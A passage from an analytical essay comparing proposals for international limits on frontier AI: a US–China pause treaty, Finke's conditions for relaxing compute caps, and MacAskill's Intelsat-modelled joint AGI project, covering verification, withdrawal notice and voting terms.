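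An executive council would run the agreement, starting with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Inspectors from both countries would have to give written permission on site for any training run that needs approval. The head of the council's technical body could change a compute threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both council members approved it. All parties would attend a review conference every three years, though Scher and colleagues accept that this interval may be too long.

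Article I prohibits activities that materially advance AI towards superintelligence "due to the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI" (artificial superintelligence), so states can't defend a project by arguing that superintelligence is still far off. Scher and colleagues explain that nobody knows where the point of no return is, so states should stop well before they might reach it. In the poker-chip experiments, people facing similar uncertainty mostly failed to cooperate. The draft's system of inspections and sanctions is meant to prevent such failures, with cyberattacks or military strikes allowed as a last resort.

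MIRI's *Summary* describes how states might reach this in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin tracking chips at home. Next, they would set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would then test verification together and negotiate limits. The incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, although neither country has promised to report training runs to the other.

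### The case for a pause on any timeline

Some campaigners argue that a pause is a good idea whatever the forecast. Their case can be put like this:

1. Nobody knows how much further AI can advance before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.
2. If that point is close, a pause could prevent a disaster.
3. If it is far away, people can still use existing AI during the pause, and lose only the benefits of better AI.
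4. A catastrophe would be far worse than a delay in those benefits.
5. So governments should pause now, without waiting to agree on a timeline.

A pause has an advantage over plans that must be complete before AGI arrives. A forecast of AGI in 2029 assumes that people keep developing AI. If a pause stops them, AGI won't arrive in 2029, and safety researchers no longer have to guess how long they have.

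Scher and colleagues also give reasons for stopping now instead of preparing to stop later. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control everyone who might run it, which requires much more intrusive monitoring than controlling training does. Over time, AI chips will spread to more places, and governments may build secret data centres. Waiting therefore makes a pause harder to carry out, even if better information would make it easier to justify.

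But the pause also assumes that governments will agree to it before the technology becomes too hard to control, even though they may not need to know when AGI will arrive. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would probably work if governments adopted it soon, and warn that technical changes could weaken it if they don't.

### Cost, duration and progress during a pause

Limits on AI would have greater drawbacks than the third step of the argument implies. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean forgoing beneficial AI, hurting industry and financial markets, giving up America's lead and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. Governments could also abuse their new powers to monitor researchers, though Scher and colleagues think an unrestricted race creates a greater risk of tyranny. They defend the agreement by arguing that even a 10% chance of human extinction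 is unacceptable, and that industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against much smaller risks.

This reply is strong for anyone who accepts the 10%. A government that thinks the chance is one in 10,000 would probably see the pause as a bad deal. Another government might accept the 10% but expect none of the danger before 2050, and so ask to keep getting the benefits of better AI until 2040. To justify stopping now, other governments would have to persuade it that its forecast was too confident or that stopping in 2040 would no longer be possible.

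The length of the pause is just as hard to agree on. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want governments to prepare for a halt that could last decades. If safety researchers were equally likely to need 3, 8 or 20 years to solve the main problems, a five-year pause would end too early in two cases out of three. A 20-year pause would always be long enough, but on average it would last almost ten years longer than necessary.

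Ending the pause when researchers succeed works well only if the parties can recognise success. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a record of solving alignment problems over several years, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Either council member could refuse to accept the evidence in order to prolong the limits.

AI could also shorten the pause by doing the safety research itself. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments should rely on this. Early AGI may not be capable enough to solve the hardest problems, while a more capable system would be riskier to build and might not be trustworthy.

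Better methods developed during the pause would also make any fixed cap on compute, and the limit on chips, less effective over time. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to fewer than two chips after two years and to less than one after three. An H100 has 3 to 10 times the computing capacity of most home computers, so regulators would have to start monitoring home computers after roughly four years. Scher and colleagues don't think governments should do this.

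Their limits on research would slow this erosion but create a new verification problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough that governments could interview many of them and monitor where they work. But they admit that a small group developing a completely different kind of AI on ordinary computers could escape notice. And as AI speeds up AI research, the number of researchers may become a worse measure of how much research is happening.

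### Seven ways to loosen a limit

Finke's study of how AI limits might end begins with earlier treaties on arms control and the environment, including the naval, non-proliferation and ozone agreements. None set criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly set out how an unhappy member could leave. Most were meant to be permanent, whereas most proposed limits on AI are meant to end once AI is safe enough, so negotiators have little to copy.

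Finke calls a condition that raises the compute cap a relaxation condition. A condition that removes the cap altogether is a termination condition, but Finke expects a series of gradual increases to be more likely. There are seven options:

- **No condition.** The limits stay unless all parties agree to change them.
- **A fixed time limit.** The limits expire on a set date unless the parties renew them.
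- **Extraordinary events.** A member may withdraw if something threatens its vital interests.
- **No AI incidents.** The parties loosen the limits if existing AI causes little harm.
- **A global project.** The parties loosen the limits for a joint AI project, which they supervise.
- **Progress in preparedness.** The parties loosen the limits when safety research and society's defences are good enough.
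- **A later specification.** The parties set up a body to work out the conditions while the limits are in force.

Finke rates these conditions on four criteria. A condition is accurate if it reflects whether the risk has fallen, and verifiable if everyone can tell when it has been met. It should also preserve national sovereignty and have a good precedent. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

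The last column below is an illustration and not part of the study. It scores low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and weights the four criteria 4, 3, 2 and 1, from most to least important in Finke's ranking.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium | 19 |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High | 19 |
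| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium | 17 |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low | 21 |
| Global project | Medium | Low | High | Low | 18 |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low | 23 |
| Later specification | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium | – |

Progress in preparedness ranks first because it is the only condition with high accuracy. Second place seems too high for "no AI incidents". Any incidents would involve AI that complies with the limits, so, as Finke acknowledges, a lack of incidents is weak evidence of what would happen without the limits. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident deliberately. If "no AI incidents" were rated low on accuracy, its total would fall to 17.

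A time limit is easy to verify, but it expires regardless of how dangerous AI is at that point. Companies that expect the limits to expire could spend the last year preparing to train much larger models, and lobbyists would know when to pressure governments.

Preparedness would be the best condition for ending the limits if people could measure it. Finke considers asking a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, the next 25 years with and without the agreement. The parties might not accept the estimate, especially if they cared more about unemployment or war. They could instead give the council narrower questions, like a list of unsolved problems in mathematics.

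Another option is to pay people to attack a model. In one experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers in ten test cases, and none succeeded in all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If a treaty's limits had been loosened based on the first result, it would have been too early.

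### Five years, and perhaps two more

Finke's recommendation combines several of these conditions. A compute cap would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. Those conditions would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The parties would then decide whether to accept them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

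The parties wouldn't have to agree in advance on when AGI will arrive or what would make it safe. But they would have seven years at most to settle the second question, while it might take researchers 20. The outcome would then depend on what happens if they still disagree:

| Agreement | Length | If the parties disagree at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | At least until the end of 1936 | One party can end it for everyone |
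| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, then a conference | A majority decides how long to extend it |
| Finke's proposal | Five years, with two more if the parties agree | The limits end |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Unlimited | The limits stay |

Finke's proposal would let a government end the limits by rejecting every condition and waiting, while the draft by Scher and colleagues would let a government keep them by vetoing every change. A government that expects AGI in 2050 would probably prefer Finke's rule, since it doubts that the limits are protecting anyone yet, and one that expects AGI in 2029 would prefer the other. So even if governments left their forecasts out of the main limits, they might argue about those forecasts again when they chose a rule for ending them.

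A compromise would be to raise the cap by a small, fixed amount if the parties couldn't agree. Neither side would then get everything it wanted by refusing to negotiate. The parties would still have to choose the amount, but a wrong choice would do less harm than ending the limits overnight or keeping them for ever.

### Four months' notice

Finke would also let a member withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. That is as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. The notice period is fairly short by ordinary standards, and would be at the 28th percentile among 86 agreements in an earlier study by Koremenos and Allison Nau.

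Finke's figure depends on members detecting an outsider's new data centre when building starts. If construction takes *b* months and members take *d* months to detect it, the notice period should be no longer than *b* − *d* months. If construction takes four months and detection takes two, a member that must give four months' notice would stay bound for two months after the outsider could begin training. If construction took 12 months and detection took two, the notice period could be as long as ten months.

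The notice period is therefore a timing assumption, though not one about when AGI will arrive. The parties could reduce the problem by updating the period each year to match the fastest recent data centre construction, but somebody might build the next one faster. Finke notes that reliable monitoring of computing power outside the agreement would make the assumption less important. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause altogether if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

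Scher and colleagues chose 12 months because they were worried about the departing member. During those months, it would have to hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and its machines for making advanced chips. This protects the countries that stay, but a government worried about a fast-moving outsider might refuse to sign if leaving meant giving up the means to compete. The ban could work for such a government only if the other members could stop the outsider.

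### Intelsat and temporary terms

Governments could also agree on temporary terms now and promise to negotiate permanent ones later. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes this for a joint project to build AGI, modelled on Intelsat, which ran the first global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States was in a hurry in the early 1960s because it wanted a victory in the space race and wanted to act before the telephone company AT&T built a system that served only rich countries.

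The United States negotiated with a small group of allies and signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after Congress had authorised the project. It began with about 60% of the votes, though important decisions also needed some support from others. In return, it promised to negotiate permanent terms later. Those talks began in 1969, and the new terms, which capped the American share of the vote at 40%, took effect in 1973.

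The promise was credible because everyone expected America's technological lead to shrink. The allies could accept a weak position in 1964 because they expected a stronger one later. The United States cared most about early decisions, such as which kind of satellite to use.

MacAskill tentatively sets out an AI version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands and Japan. China could join later. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Members would ban frontier training outside the project.

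This project would build AGI rather than prevent it. It might well do so sooner than companies would, because it would fund training runs perhaps 3 to 10 times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts this because a project without close competitors could slow down at the most dangerous moments, even if only for a few months at a time.

The draft treaty gives the founders until five years after AGI is developed, or until 2045 if that is sooner, to agree on permanent terms. If AGI arrived in 2028, the deadline would be 2033. If AGI had not arrived by 2040, the deadline would be 2045, whether or not AGI existed by then. The fixed date avoids the problem with the seabed review, which would have been delayed for as long as nobody mined.

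The five-year term is more questionable. MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. A system that was brilliant at research but couldn't replace a plumber might not meet this definition, so the five years could start long after AI had changed the balance of power. If AI then improved very quickly, five years could be long enough for the country with the most control to stop needing its partners.

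Forethought recognises that the United States may be less willing to trade away future influence if it expects its lead to grow. Its partners would also have reason to doubt the promise, because they could be much weaker by the time the permanent talks began. They could reduce this risk by writing into the interim treaty a smaller American share of the vote that would take effect automatically if the talks failed. MacAskill also wants every founder to be able to use kill switches in the project's data centres, which would give the partners some leverage as long as the switches worked.
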